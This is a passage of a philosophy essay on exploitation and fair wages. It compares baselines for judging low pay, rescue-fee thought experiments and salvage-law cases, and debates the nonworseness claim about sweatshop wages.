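| Baseline | What she would have | Her wage of $200 by comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | $120 | $80 more | Better off |
| What she could normally expect | $120 | $80 more | Better off |
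| Without this employer | $170 | $30 more | Better off |
| If the employer had met its duties | $300 | $100 less | Worse off |
| In a just economy | $260 | $60 less | Worse off |
| The best offer the firm could afford | $430 | $230 less | Worse off |

The verdicts change with the wage. At $160 she would still be better off than before, but worse off than at the rival firm. At $280 she would earn more than in a just economy, but less than this employer owed her. By the affordability baseline she is worse off at any wage that leaves the firm a profit, which is a reason to doubt that this baseline could be the standard of fairness by itself. Accounting can establish the $430, but showing that the firm should have paid anything close to it takes a moral argument.

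The comparison must also include any harm the job does her. If the pictures are violent, and labelling them is as bad for her as losing $60 a month, the job is worth only $140 a month to her. That is more than her odd jobs earned her but less than the rival would have paid her for harmless work.

### Does a moralised baseline assume its conclusion?

If a critic says that paying a worker $200 is unfair because fair pay would be $300, a defender can reply that the critic has assumed what he set out to prove, since only someone who already thinks $200 is too little would accept $300 as the baseline.

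Zimmerman raised a similar objection to Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that a worker who must choose between working and starving still chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. Zimmerman pointed out that whether capitalism coerces workers would then depend entirely on whether capitalism is just. Once we had settled that, he wrote, "who would care" whether wage bargains were coercive? He thought that people who complain of coercion are complaining about a loss of freedom, and that a good theory should explain the wrong by what happens to the worker's freedom. This is why he wanted a baseline without moral content.

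Nozick's argument also shows that a moralised baseline need not favour the worker. If a firm's only duties are to avoid force and fraud, it would have met them by making no offer, and the $300 in the table becomes $170. A libertarian and Berkey would then reach opposite verdicts with the same kind of baseline. They disagree about what firms owe to poor people, and using a moralised baseline doesn't resolve that disagreement.

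Berkey answers the charge of circularity with the case of a person stuck in a pit. A passer-by could easily get her out, but threatens to walk away unless she agrees to pay him a large sum. We can know that he ought to help her without a theory of exploitation. His duty sets the baseline, and the baseline then explains what is wrong with his price, so the argument isn't circular. A duty like this is harder to find in the case of a wage, because a firm normally has no duty to hire any particular applicant. Berkey's solution is that the firm owes its duty to the whole class of people desperate enough to accept its terms. Whether that is plausible depends on whether a firm may decline to hire any of them.

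Wertheimer made more modest use of moralised baselines in his 1996 book *Exploitation*. We can say that the firm benefits the woman by less than it should, or that it makes her worse off than she should have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the book, holds that our final judgment of the firm will be the same either way. The moralised baseline is then only a way of stating the conclusion, and the argument for $300 has to come from a theory of fair wages. This seems to be the best reply to the objection. A critic argues in a circle only if his sole reason for thinking that fair terms are $300 is that $200 is exploitative.

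Keeping morality out altogether is also hard. *Are Markets Coercive?* discusses the legal scholar Robert Hale's argument that private property is coercive because the state enforces the owner's power to keep others out. But the state also enforces people's control over their own bodies, so by Hale's reasoning a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it, which seems absurd. A purely factual test can show that someone's refusal leaves another person with fewer options, but deciding which refusals are objectionable takes a moral judgment.

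### How poor alternatives lower the standard

The usual complaint about the no-deal baseline is the one that the vegetable seller's case illustrated: an employer can pay the least to those whose alternatives are worst. Requiring the employer to share the gains does not remove the problem. Suppose that a fair wage divides the gain from the deal equally, which is one theory among several. The fair wage is then halfway between what the worker would have had without the deal and the $430 that her work is worth to the firm:

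fair wage = (no-deal income + 430) ÷ 2

For the woman with the rival offer of $170, the formula gives $300, the table's figure for fair terms. Her neighbour does the same work equally well, but the rival would have turned her down, leaving her with $120. Her fair wage by the same formula is $275. Under this theory, a worker's fair wage falls by 50 cents for every dollar her alternatives get worse. So even a moralised baseline can depend on the no-deal baseline.

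*Trade, Exploitation, and the Problem of Unequal Opportunity Costs* (2021) presents this as a dilemma for theories that explain exploitation as a failure of reciprocity. An opportunity cost is what someone gives up by taking a deal. If a theory counts opportunity costs, it implies that people with better alternatives deserve a larger share of the benefits, which is implausible. If it ignores them, it has a problem wherever people can swap one kind of cost for another. Suppose one worker pays someone $50 a month to look after her market stall while she is at the office, and another closes hers and loses $50 a month in sales. It would be strange to count the payment but not the lost sales when judging what is fair.

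The paper considers fixing this with a hypothetical baseline where everyone's opportunity costs are equal. If we treat the neighbour as though she too could have earned $170, both women should get $300. But then we can no longer tell whether a deal is exploitative by looking at that deal alone. We also have to decide what alternatives the neighbour ought to have had, which brings back the moral assumptions that the no-deal baseline avoided.

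A defender of the no-deal baseline can answer that nobody should have used it to set wages. At $200 a month, the neighbour gains $80 from the job while the woman with the rival offer gains $30, and a charity deciding where to create jobs would want to know this.

### If another firm would have come

So far the example has assumed that the rival was about to hire the woman, but people seldom know what would have happened. If the rival had a one in two chance of making an offer, her expected income without this firm was $145 a month, and a job at $160 looks like a gain of $15. But if the rival would have made the offer, the job has cost her $10 a month. The Nairobi trial averaged over many such possibilities, so it gives a good estimate of the gain for a typical applicant but a poor one for any particular person.

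The no-deal baseline is also puzzling when we know what would have happened. Suppose two firms are each ready to pay her $200. If either had stayed away, the other would have hired her, so by this baseline neither firm benefits her. Yet together they have raised her income by $80. If only one firm operates in the district, it gets credit for the whole $80. The same wage therefore looks most beneficial when it comes from an employer with no competitors, which is also the employer best placed to underpay. The man with the only boat within reach is an extreme case.

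The answer depends on what we imagine removing. To find out whether outsourced data work has been good for Nairobi, we can imagine the city without any of it. To find out what Sama added, we can imagine the city without Sama but with its competitors still there. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a company should not take credit for the industry's whole effect, and a critic of the industry can't dismiss the jobs on the ground that some other firm would have provided them.

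Moralised baselines are no more certain. If a firm owes its duty to a class of people, as Berkey thinks, it could have met that duty by paying someone else $300, and the woman might have worked for the rival for $170. Berkey accepts that the firm's exploitation can then wrong rejected applicants as well as the workers it hired. It is even harder to know what she would have had in a just economy. Without the relevant injustices, her city might have no data-labelling firms, and she might be a civil servant or a farmer. Philosophers who use this baseline can at best correct for particular injustices whose effects on wages they can estimate, such as the union ban in the example.

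### Benefit and fairness

Much of the trouble comes from using one baseline to show both that a worker benefits from a job and that its terms are fair. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives a simple case of a deal that benefits the buyer even though its terms may be unfair. After a blizzard, a hardware shop raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30. Suppose a shovel is now worth $40 to a customer. She gains $10 by buying it, but pays $15 more than she would have the day before. If $15 was the fair price, one could say that the shop has harmed her, because she is worse off than she would have been on fair terms. The entry replies that calling her gain a harm would change nothing, because we would still need to distinguish her from someone who, like a slave, is worse off than they would be with either fair terms or no deal.

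In Berkey's example, an employer starts with a welfare level of 100 and a very poor worker starts with 10. After they make a deal, he has 110 and she has 12. She is 2 better off than with no deal, but that comparison doesn't show whether it was fair for him to gain 10. Likewise, the woman in the table earns $30 more than the rival would have paid, which is good evidence that the job benefits her but leaves open whether her wage is fair. Critics can make the opposite mistake of inferring from an unfair wage that she would be better off without the job. If a fair wage is $300 a month, the firm underpays her by $100, but getting it shut down would still cost her $30 a month.

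The terms of a deal may be fair even when one party is worse off than she would be in a just world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Matt Zwolinski in which an arsonist burns down a house and a contractor rebuilds it at the normal price. The owner is much worse off because of the arson, and the contractor has made money from a crime, but he has not exploited her. Ferguson's theory can explain why. It counts a deal as exploitative only if injustice has reduced the victim's bargaining power, and the other party gains from that and believes that this is so. The contractor charges what he would have charged anyone, so he gains nothing from any weakness in her bargaining position. To base a charge of exploitation on the $260 in the table, a critic would have to show that the union ban let the firm pay less than it otherwise could have.

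Defenders who conclude from the trial that Sama's pay in Nairobi was fair must also assume something further, such as that any deal which benefits both sides is fair. Critics who call the pay unfair because it fell short of a living wage are assuming that Sama or OpenAI owed the workers one.

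## What is wrong with charging a drowning man for his rescue?

The boat owner's deal clearly benefits the drowning man. If the boat owner still does wrong, there are four main possible explanations: he sells help that he already owes, he charges more than a fair price, he uses the man's desperation, or the man's consent is defective. All four fit the original story, so changing one feature at a time is a better way to find out which of them matters.

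### Changing the story

Suppose the rescue takes ten minutes of rowing on a calm lake, the boat owner's time and trouble are worth $20, and the drowning man has savings of $50,000. If the boat owner asks for all $50,000, nearly everyone will call this extortion. If he asks for $20, he may seem petty, but he has hardly wronged anyone. If he has to throw $3,000 worth of fish overboard to make room, asking for $3,000 seems reasonable, at least if the man can afford it. A large fee is not wrong in itself, because it may only repay what the rescue cost.

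The danger to the boat owner also counts toward a fair fee, though it is harder to put a dollar figure on. If a storm gave him a one in ten chance of drowning, hardly anyone would say that he had to go out, and he could fairly ask for much more than $20. If he would not go for less than $50,000, a fee of that size only makes the trip worth the risk to him. But if he would have gone for $5,000, he is charging the other $45,000 because the drowning man has nobody else to ask.

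If there were a second boat on the calm lake, the two owners would undercut each other until the fee fell to about $20, even if neither became any kinder. The man would need a rescue as badly as before, but he would no longer depend on one person. If the owners instead agreed that both would ask for $50,000, he would be no better off than with one boat.

So far the boat owner has been a passer-by. Someone else might keep a boat and crew on the lake for emergencies, at a cost of $100,000 a year, and save 20 people in a typical year. He has to charge each of them $5,000 to break even, although each rescue still takes ten minutes. A passer-by who charged $5,000 would be profiteering, but this owner would only be covering his costs.

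### Four explanations

The duty of easy rescue is the duty to save someone from grave harm when the rescuer can do so with little risk or sacrifice. If the boat owner has this duty, he is charging the drowning man for help he already owes him, like a firefighter who demands cash before putting out a fire. This explains why even $1,000 is too much on the calm lake. It also explains why a boat owner who rows on without naming a price acts wrongly. A theory of fair prices can't explain this, since he charges nothing. The duty needn't rule out asking for repayment, because someone who is obliged to help isn't always obliged to bear the cost.

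In the storm, however, the boat owner has no duty to go, so by this explanation no fee he asks would be wrong. The explanation also seems to imply that the lifeboat crew must rescue people for $20 each, since each rescue is easy once the boat is on the water, and the service would soon go bankrupt. We can avoid this by counting a share of the yearly expenses as part of the cost of each rescue, but then the explanation depends largely on an idea of what a fair fee should cover.

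One possible explanation is that a fee is wrong when it exceeds the rescuer's costs plus reasonable pay for effort and risk. By this standard, $3,000 for the fish and $5,000 for the lifeboat are acceptable, $50,000 on the calm lake is wrong, and part of the fee in the storm may be wrong too. But it is hard to say what pay is reasonable. Locke relied on the going price, but when there is only one boat on the lake, the going price is whatever its owner asks.

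Perhaps the rescuer wrongs the man by using his desperation against him. This would explain why a second boat matters so much, and why the extra $45,000 in the storm is more troubling than the first $5,000. But every paid rescuer profits from someone's distress, as do surgeons and emergency plumbers, so the objection must be to a price that rises with the customer's need. Even that seems too narrow, because a boat owner who painted "Rescues $50,000" on his hull years ago and charges everybody the same is no better than the first one, though he doesn't adjust his price to anyone's need.

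The remaining possibility is that the man's consent is defective, because he agrees only to avoid death. Some courts have thought this enough to release him from the contract. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Cooper 1996), a lecture by an Australian federal judge, cites a nineteenth-century French decision about a rescue at sea. The court held that consent given out of fear of a real, considerable and present evil is not free, and that the person who gave it can have the contract annulled. But the man who pays $20 has no more choice than the man who pays $50,000. If desperation cancels one agreement, it cancels both, and no honest rescuer could rely on a bargain.

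The man may also understand what he is doing. Denning (1974), in *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy*, an English judgment that compared several kinds of unequal bargain, noted that a person in extreme need may knowingly accept terrible terms to get out of trouble. A more careful version of the argument allows consent to be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. *Coercion and coercive offers* reports that Wertheimer and the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg agree on this point. The man's agreement could then permit the boat owner to haul him aboard without binding him to pay the whole fee, but we would still need to know how much he has to pay.

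| Case | Sells what he owes | Unfair price | Uses desperation | Defective consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm lake, fee of $50,000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Calm lake, fee of $20 | Acceptable if the duty allows repayment | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Calm lake, two boats compete, fee of $25 | Slightly wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable | Arguably acceptable, since he can choose |
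| Storm, fee of $50,000 from someone who would go for $5,000 | Acceptable | Wrong, if $5,000 is fair pay for the risk | Wrong | Wrong |
| Lifeboat, fee of $5,000 | Wrong, unless yearly expenses count | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong |

The fair-price column comes closest to what most people would probably say about these cases. But it is incomplete, because it doesn't account for the boat owner who rows on, and it has little practical use until someone puts a figure on the fair price.

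### Real bargains at sea

Courts have set payments for rescues at sea for centuries. Salvage is the legal term for saving a ship or its cargo from danger at sea, and the rescuer is called a salvor. In *The Elfrida*, an 1898 US Supreme Court judgment, Justice Brown quoted an old sea code, the Rules of Oléron, on captains who promised their rescuers a third or a half of the goods saved. The code required judges to set the promise aside and reward the rescuers for their pains and labour instead.

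The real case most like the drowning man's is *The Medina*. On 30 September 1875 the steamship Medina, carrying 550 pilgrims from Sumatra to Jeddah, struck a rock in the Red Sea. Cooper recounts that the passengers and crew barely had room to stand on the rock, which rose six feet above the water. The next day another steamer, the Timor, saw their signals. The Medina's captain offered £1,500 and then £2,000 for a passage to Jeddah. The Timor's captain demanded £4,000, as much as the pilgrims' voyage from Sumatra had cost, and refused to let an arbitrator settle the sum. The weather was fine, but everyone on the rock could have drowned if it had changed. The Medina's captain agreed to pay the £4,000.

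His employers then refused to pay, and in 1876 the English courts sided with them. One of the appeal judges called the price "grossly exorbitant" and the captain's predicament "compulsion to the mind of any honest man". The Timor's owners got £1,800, less than their captain had turned down at the rock.

*Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard*, Lennox-King's study of duress in salvage law, quotes the test from *The Rialto* (1891) for bargains made in distress. The judge reasoned that salvors and the people they help are generally on unequal terms, and that this alone does not invalidate their agreement. A court will refuse to uphold it if the sum is also exorbitant. The test therefore requires both the use of desperation and an unfair price, two of the explanations above. The table shows how it worked in *The Medina* and in some of the cases that Brown surveyed.

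| Case | Agreed fee | What the salvors saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Medina* | £4,000 | 550 pilgrims and the crew | Cut to £1,800 |
| *The Silesia* | £15,000 | Property worth £108,000 | Cut to £7,000 |
| *The Rialto* | £6,000 | Property worth £38,000 | Cut to £3,000 |
| *The Prinz Heinrich* | £2,200 | A ship that later sold for £3,500, and cargo valued at £14,000 | Upheld |
| *The Agnes I. Grace* | $5,000 | A schooner that sold for $5,030, and $7,000 of cargo | Upheld |

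The judges evidently did not apply a maximum percentage. The salvors of the Silesia agreed a fee of about 14% of the value of what they saved, and the court cut it by more than half. Those of the Agnes I. Grace kept a fee of about 40% of the combined value of the schooner, at her sale price, and her cargo. But the Silesia had drifted for days in the Atlantic, and the only rescuers who came threatened to leave her, while the schooner lay within easy reach of Savannah, where her captain could have hired other tugs. In *Blackburn v. The Wellington*, an American case of 1891, the judge thought the price "undoubtedly too large" but upheld it. The captain could have summoned other tugs from the Columbia River, and the tow involved some danger. The captain of the Prinz Heinrich had no such choice, because his ship was aground on a remote coast, but the salvors' price was reasonable for the job.

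Two other cases are standard examples of what a salvor may not do. Denning recalled that in *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), a rescuer refused to help with a rope unless he got £1,000. Cooper considers the demand clearly extortionate. In *Post v. Jones*, decided in the 1850s, the US Supreme Court said that a salvor may not "avail himself of the calamities of others to drive a bargain". It added that courts would not let anyone turn a public duty into a trade for profit, which is close to the idea that the salvor is selling help he already owes.

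That idea applies more clearly in *Cargo ex Woosung*, a case about a government ship whose officers demanded half the proceeds of the cargo they saved from a wreck. The English Court of Appeal agreed that the officers could earn a reward, but said they could not withhold help until the captain accepted their terms. Private salvors have more freedom. Lennox-King explains that they may refuse to act except on their own terms, and that wanting to make money does not disqualify them from a reward.

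Courts will also raise a price. Brown mentions seven longshoremen who risked their lives for two hours to save a ship called the Phantom. They had agreed to do it for eight shillings and sixpence, little more than a shilling each, and the judge set the agreement aside because the pay was so low. The duty of easy rescue and the desperation of the ship's owner can't easily explain the case, since it was the rescuers who got the bad deal. It makes sense if the court was concerned with fair terms for both sides.

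Brown nonetheless warned against rewriting every bargain that looks unreasonable afterwards. He thought this would make salvage contracts worthless and leave salvors to rely on judges' generosity. A court should instead consider what the parties knew when they agreed, including the value of the property, the danger, the likely labour and the chance that the salvor would earn nothing. In *The Strathgarry*, a captain with a disabled engine agreed to pay £500 for half an hour's towing, and he had to pay even though the tow did him no good.

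The 1989 Salvage Convention, an international treaty, now contains a similar rule. Marten explains in *Third-Party Agreements in the Salvage Context* that under Article 7 a tribunal may annul or change a contract made under undue influence or the influence of danger if its terms are inequitable. Under Article 16, people owe nothing to a salvor who saves their lives, unless national law provides otherwise. A drowning passenger could therefore keep his savings, while the owner of the ship or cargo pays for its rescue.

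Most captains now use a standard contract, Lloyd's Open Form, instead of haggling. Arbitrators in London settle the fee after the rescue, so a ship can get help at once without letting the salvor set the price while the danger lasts. The Timor's captain refused an arrangement of this kind.

### What would competing rescuers charge?

A court that cuts salvors' fees must still leave them a reason to attempt rescues. Landes and Posner (1978), in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers*, used economics to work out what a rescue should cost. They took the prices that competing professional rescuers would charge as a benchmark for the law in cases where the victim and the rescuer can deal only with each other.

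In their model, as in traditional salvage, the rescuer gets nothing if he fails. Competition drives his expected earnings down to the cost of the attempt, so that

fee for a successful rescue = cost of an attempt ÷ probability of success

If a rescue attempt costs $1,000 and succeeds one time in four, the rescuer has to charge $4,000 for each success to break even. A judge who looked only at the successful rescue would see a fee four times the cost. This is a good reason not to treat every large fee as extortion.

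The model also gives the share of the saved property's value that should go to the rescuer. This share is the percentage rise in the chance of success divided by the percentage increase in effort that produces it. If 10% more tugs and pumps would raise the chance of saving a ship by 4%, say from 50% to 52%, the rescuer's share is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. On the calm lake, the boat owner would almost certainly succeed however hard he rowed, so his share is close to zero. Competing rescuers would charge little for an easy rescue even if the victim stood to lose everything, and in that case the economists' price matches the moral verdict.

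A lone rescuer can demand nearly everything the victim would otherwise lose. The model suggests why the law should prevent this even if its only aim is efficiency. When rescue becomes more expensive, potential victims buy less of it and spend more on their own safety. If any passing steamer could charge most of a ship's value for a tow, shipowners would buy spare engines and extra pumps even where an occasional tow at cost would be cheaper. But if fees are too low, nobody will keep a salvage tug ready.

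Landes and Posner concluded that salvage law fits their model of professional rescue. Courts can be generous when the price is fair and the rescuer useful. The ship insurer Steamship Mutual describes a tug that quickly got a vessel called the Tramp out of difficulty. The ordinary tariff would have been £625, but the court awarded £12,500, partly to encourage others to help. Lennox-King points out that such awards pay for salvage fleets that spend much of their time waiting, and that there is normally no fire brigade at sea. On land, someone who carries a neighbour's valuables out of a burning house has no comparable claim to a reward.

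The economic argument explains the size of these awards better than it explains what the Timor's captain did wrong. If the Medina's owners had paid the full £4,000, the money would have moved from one shipping company to another and nobody else would have been poorer. The harm to efficiency comes from what other shipowners would do if they expected the same treatment. But most people object to how the captain treated the pilgrims on the rock, and would object even if no other ship ever sailed that way. The model also assumes that victims care only about their average losses. That may be reasonable for an insured shipping company, but a drowning man can't average his loss over many accidents.

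### Price gouging

Landes and Posner also defended the traditional common-law rule that a bystander who lets a stranger drown owes the stranger's family nothing. They argued that liability for failing to rescue would work like a tax. A strong swimmer who might have to pay damages would have a reason to avoid the beach, which would be less safe without him.

Brake (2020), in *Price gouging and the duty of easy rescue*, is more willing to put the duty into law, at least for sellers. Price gouging means charging much more than usual for necessities after a disaster. Brake argues that it is fundamentally wrong because it violates the duty of easy rescue, whereas critics usually call it exploitative, unequal or greedy. She also argues that the law can reasonably enforce the duty in this setting, even if doing so elsewhere is controversial. Her argument is attractive partly because it doesn't require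 her to define exploitation first. A shop with bottled water can save thirsty people at little cost to itself, so it is not allowed to hold out for $20 a bottle.

The usual defence of gouging is that high prices bring in more supplies. A trader 300 miles away may load a truck with generators only if he can charge enough to cover the trip and the risk of arriving too late. But this does little to excuse the shop, which already has its water. The trader resembles the boat owner who has to throw away his fish, and under the duty of easy rescue he could recover a cost of that kind. A defender can reply that shops will stock more water before the next storm if they expect to profit from it, which makes them more like the lifeboat. How much more is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between water and generators.

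The duty also doesn't fit ordinary sales very well. It covers grave harm, so it may apply to water or insulin but hardly to the $30 snow shovel after the blizzard. When it does apply, it can require more of the seller than charging the usual price. If a customer will die without insulin and has no money, a seller who can easily spare a dose should presumably give it to her. A ban on price increases would let him turn her away as long as he charged the normal price. The ban could also help customers who were in no danger. Brake's argument therefore supports a limit on gouging in real emergencies better than a general rule about fair prices.

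Her account treats corporations differently from individual entrepreneurs, and the duty gives a natural reason for this. Holding prices steady for a week might cost a supermarket chain very little, but it might cost a man with one truck most of his savings. The same price increase could therefore be a failure of duty by the chain and fair pay for a costly rescue by the man.

### Benefit is not enough

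Fees of $20, $5,000 and $50,000 all leave the drowning man far better off than no deal, but on the calm lake only the $20 fee is clearly acceptable. So a deal can leave someone better off than no deal and still have unacceptable terms. Anyone who denies this has to defend charging $50,000 for ten minutes' rowing. The conclusion doesn't depend on choosing among the four explanations, because that fee is unacceptable under all of them.

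The gain still counts for something, and a rule that drove the lifeboat off the lake would be a poor way to protect swimmers.

The case is less decisive in a storm, when the boat owner is permitted to stay ashore. He can argue that he does the drowning man no wrong by offering a rescue the man prefers to none. The duty of easy rescue doesn't rebut this, because a rescue in a storm isn't easy. A critic of the fee has to argue that the price is unfair or that the owner is wrong to take advantage of the man's desperation.

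Salvage law gives the critic some support. The court in *The Rialto* halved the rescuer's fee, even though salvage, by a standard definition that Lennox-King quotes, is a service the rescuer had no existing obligation to provide. But judges in such cases are deciding which debts to enforce, partly with the aim of keeping rescuers in business, and they have treated rescue at sea as an exception. Denning contrasted the salvor's customer with a homeless man who agrees to a high rent just to get a roof over his head. The common law will not lower that man's rent, he wrote, and leaves the matter to Parliament. Denning wanted a general principle for bargains in which one side's need had gravely weakened its position, but the House of Lords later rejected it.

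## If a company may hire no one, can it be wrong to hire for little?

A company that had no duty to hire anyone in a poor country can defend its low wages there the way the boat owner in the storm defends his fee, by pointing out that the workers are better off than if it had stayed away. Philosophers have turned this defence into a formal argument, and critics of low wages have to find a mistake in it.

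### The nonworseness claim

Return to the worker who would accept $1 an hour and whose work is worth $5 an hour to the employer. Suppose a firm offers her $1.50, and that a fair wage would be $3. The firm can argue as follows:

1. The firm may decline to hire her.
2. Hiring her at $1.50 is better for her than not hiring her. She agrees to it, and it harms nobody else.
3. If an option is permissible, and an alternative is better for the people involved, has their agreement and harms nobody else, then the alternative is permissible too.
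4. So the firm may hire her at $1.50.

The argument comes from Wertheimer's *Exploitation*, in which someone accused of making an unfair deal replies that he had a right to make no deal at all, and that a deal which leaves the other person better off can't be seriously wrong. This reply relies on what Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim, that a consensual deal which benefits both sides and harms no one else cannot be morally worse than no deal. Wertheimer rejected the claim, but it has since become a standard defence of sweatshops.

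Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, illustrates the appeal of the nonworseness claim with two electronics companies. One has its products made in Chinese sweatshops, and people condemn it for the wages. The other makes everything in automated factories in California, and people praise it, although it does nothing for poor workers in China.

*Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci 2019) traces how the philosopher Matt Zwolinski came to rely increasingly on the nonworseness claim. In 2007 Zwolinski challenged critics of sweatshops to explain how giving poor workers a small benefit could be worse than giving them none, which is what most of us give them. A year later, writing about price gouging, he added that it seems unfair to burden someone with extra duties when he is already doing more than morality requires. By 2012 he and Benjamin Powell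 argued that the case against sweatshops fails on grounds that any reasonable moral theory should accept.

Step 2 can be false, for example if the work makes a labeller seriously ill. But many low-paid jobs do benefit the people who take them, so we should also ask what follows when step 2 is true.

### Must the firm hire somebody?

Horton rejects step 1 in *The Exploitation Problem* (2019). Muñoz explains Horton's example in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, without a day off. Bob accepts, because going blind would be worse. It seems wrong to treat him like this, yet it also seems that keeping your $1,000 would have been permissible.

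Horton denies that you may send Bob away. Suppose each day of Bob's work is worth $50 to you, and you would break even if you asked him for 20 days instead of 100. Horton holds that it is wrong not to spare someone a serious harm when you can do so without leaving anyone worse off or breaking any other moral rule. It is therefore wrong to send Bob away, and also wrong to make the deal for 100 days. By the same reasoning, if low pay would leave a worker in serious hardship, a firm that breaks even at $5 an hour may neither pay her $1.50 nor leave her without a job.

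This principle doesn't require anyone to lose money, but it covers a great many companies. Any business that could employ a desperate person somewhere in the world and break even on the hire would be acting wrongly if it didn't, at least until the effort became a real burden.

Muñoz objects that breaking even isn't always possible. Suppose contract law leaves you only three options: keep the money, give it to Bob or send him to the sweatshop for 100 days. Giving it away is costly, so you may refuse, and under Horton's principle it is no longer wrong to keep it. Profiting from Bob's 100 days still looks exploitative. Muñoz thinks real cases can be like this and cites foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong, many of whom work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and who must leave the country if they quit and can't find a new employer within two weeks. The government is weighing economic growth against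 benefits to migrants, and it probably doesn't know which policy would let it break even. The objection matters less for an ordinary wage, because an employer who pays by the hour can nearly always raise the rate a little.

Berkey also denies that firms may simply stay away, since he thinks they have a duty to benefit poor people. He bases this duty partly on the injustice that multinational companies profit from. In *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, he uses an invented drug to show who can complain when someone neglects such a duty. A man has one dose, which cost him $10. Ten people will die without it, and he offers it to any one of them in exchange for 90% of her income for life. All ten beg to be chosen. He picks one, and the other nine die.

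Berkey argues that the man owed it to all ten people to give one of them the dose at a reasonable price, so all ten have a complaint. If anything, the nine who died have a stronger complaint than the woman he exploited, since she is at least alive. This supports Berkey's view that a firm that underpays its workers may also wrong the applicants it rejected. *The Nonworseness Claim and Oppressive Double Binds* (Landström, 2025) reports that Berkey accepts a narrow version of the nonworseness claim, which holds that if a firm may refuse to deal with someone, a consensual deal that benefits her cannot wrong her alone.

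On Berkey's view, a multinational that never sent any work to Kenya and did nothing else for poor people might be at least as much at fault as OpenAI. But the drug case starts from a duty that nearly everyone accepts, because saving a life with a $10 dose is easy. A company's duty to hire or help poor people is much more controversial, and anyone who thinks a company may do neither needs a different answer to the argument.

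### Saving one child when you could save two

An earlier paper by Horton contains a good counterexample to step 3, although the step looks obvious. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) examines the counterexample in detail. In Muñoz's version, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can hold open a small gap, which would let one child escape, or a larger gap, which would let both escape. Holding open either gap would crush both your arms.

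| What you do | Cost to you | Children saved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 | Permissible |
| Hold open the small gap | Both arms | 1 | Wrong |
| Hold open the large gap | Both arms | 2 | Permissible |

You may do nothing, because nobody has to give up both arms for strangers. But if you do give them up, it is wrong to save only one child and leave the other to die for no reason. Yet saving only one is better for that child than doing nothing and no worse for the other, so by step 3 it should be permissible.

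Step 3 is mistaken because it compares only two options. Losing your arms to save one child is permissible and heroic if you can't save the other, but wrong if you could save both by making the same sacrifice. Likewise, we can't tell whether a wage of $1.50 is permissible just by comparing it with no job, because the firm could also have paid $3.

The case creates a puzzle. If one option is permissible and another is wrong, it seems you ought to choose the permissible one. That would mean you ought to save neither child rather than only one, which seems terrible advice for someone willing to save one.

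Horton's solution is that a person willing to lose his arms to save one child can't use that loss as an excuse for not saving the other, so he has to save both. Pummer sees two difficulties with this. It implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond his duty, because his willingness creates the duty. It also asks more of generous people than of selfish ones. If two people both walk away with their arms intact, only the one who had been willing to help has done wrong.

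Pummer instead rejects the principle that produced the bad advice. In another of his cases, one button will save a hundred children, and a second will save the same hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. If you press either, you will die in agony, so it is permissible to press neither. It is wrong to press the first, because the second does more good without requiring a greater sacrifice. But if you are not going to press the second, it would be absurd to say that you ought to let the hundred children die.

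He concludes that there are *conditional permissions*, which depend on what else you are going to do. You ought to save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may save one or neither. Saving only one is still wrong, because you could have saved both, but once you have ruled that out, you are not required to leave both to die.

Muñoz explains the same verdicts by separating moral reasons from prerogatives. A prerogative, as he uses the word, makes it permissible to protect your own interests without making it morally better to do so. You have a prerogative to keep your arms, but not to save one child instead of two, because you would lose your arms either way.

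But this doesn't yet show that the $1.50 wage is wrong. Saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice, whereas raising the wage from $1.50 to $3 costs the firm $1.50 for every hour she works. Muñoz sees the problem in Bob's case, where giving him the money outright would cost you everything he could have made for you. If people may protect their own interests, it isn't obvious why a firm may not protect its profits. Muñoz thinks exploitation must involve some deeper wrong than a failure to be generous, but he doesn't claim to have found it.

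### Who made the gains?

Kates proposes such an explanation. Suppose a man bakes a cake by himself and gives his neighbour a slice. She has no right to complain that it is small, since the cake was his. Now suppose he has an oven and ingredients but can't bake, so she bakes the cake in his kitchen. He could have asked someone else, or nobody. But they made this cake together, so it is partly hers, and he can't decide by himself how much of it she gets.

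Kates compares working for a firm to baking a cake with someone. The firm and the worker produce the gain jointly, and each has a claim to a share in proportion to their contribution. If part of the extra $1.50 an hour already belongs to the worker, the firm makes no sacrifice when it pays her that part.

On this view the firm has a conditional duty. It doesn't have to hire her, but if it does, it must pay her fairly. Similarly, nobody has to marry or have children, but people who do take on duties to their families. Defenders of low wages can accept those examples and deny that employment is like them, so Kates bases his argument on what employers and workers do together.

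Some conditional duties would be absurd, such as Faraci's example of a rule that you don't have to give to charity, but if you give anything, you must give 10% of your income. This would penalise small acts of generosity. Zwolinski sees a similar unfairness in asking more of a firm that already benefits poor people. Faraci replies that the firm, unlike a donor, is accused of keeping too much of what it and the worker produced together. This complaint can't arise if there is no deal.

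Faraci also thinks that the nonworseness argument begs the question by leaving fairness out. If a worker complains that she was forced into a deal, it is no answer to say that a deal can't be wrong if it makes everyone better off. In the same way, the nonworseness argument doesn't answer a worker who complains that her pay is unfair. Kates, more charitably, says that defenders of low wages do care about fairness, but think a wage is fair if the worker agreed to it and it beats her alternatives.

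Berkey argues that critics focus too much on fairness. Kates reports his example of an employer with two equally qualified applicants, one very poor and the other quite well off.

| Option | Who gets the job | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| A | The poor applicant | Fair |
| B | The poor applicant | Unfair |
| C | The well-off applicant | Fair |

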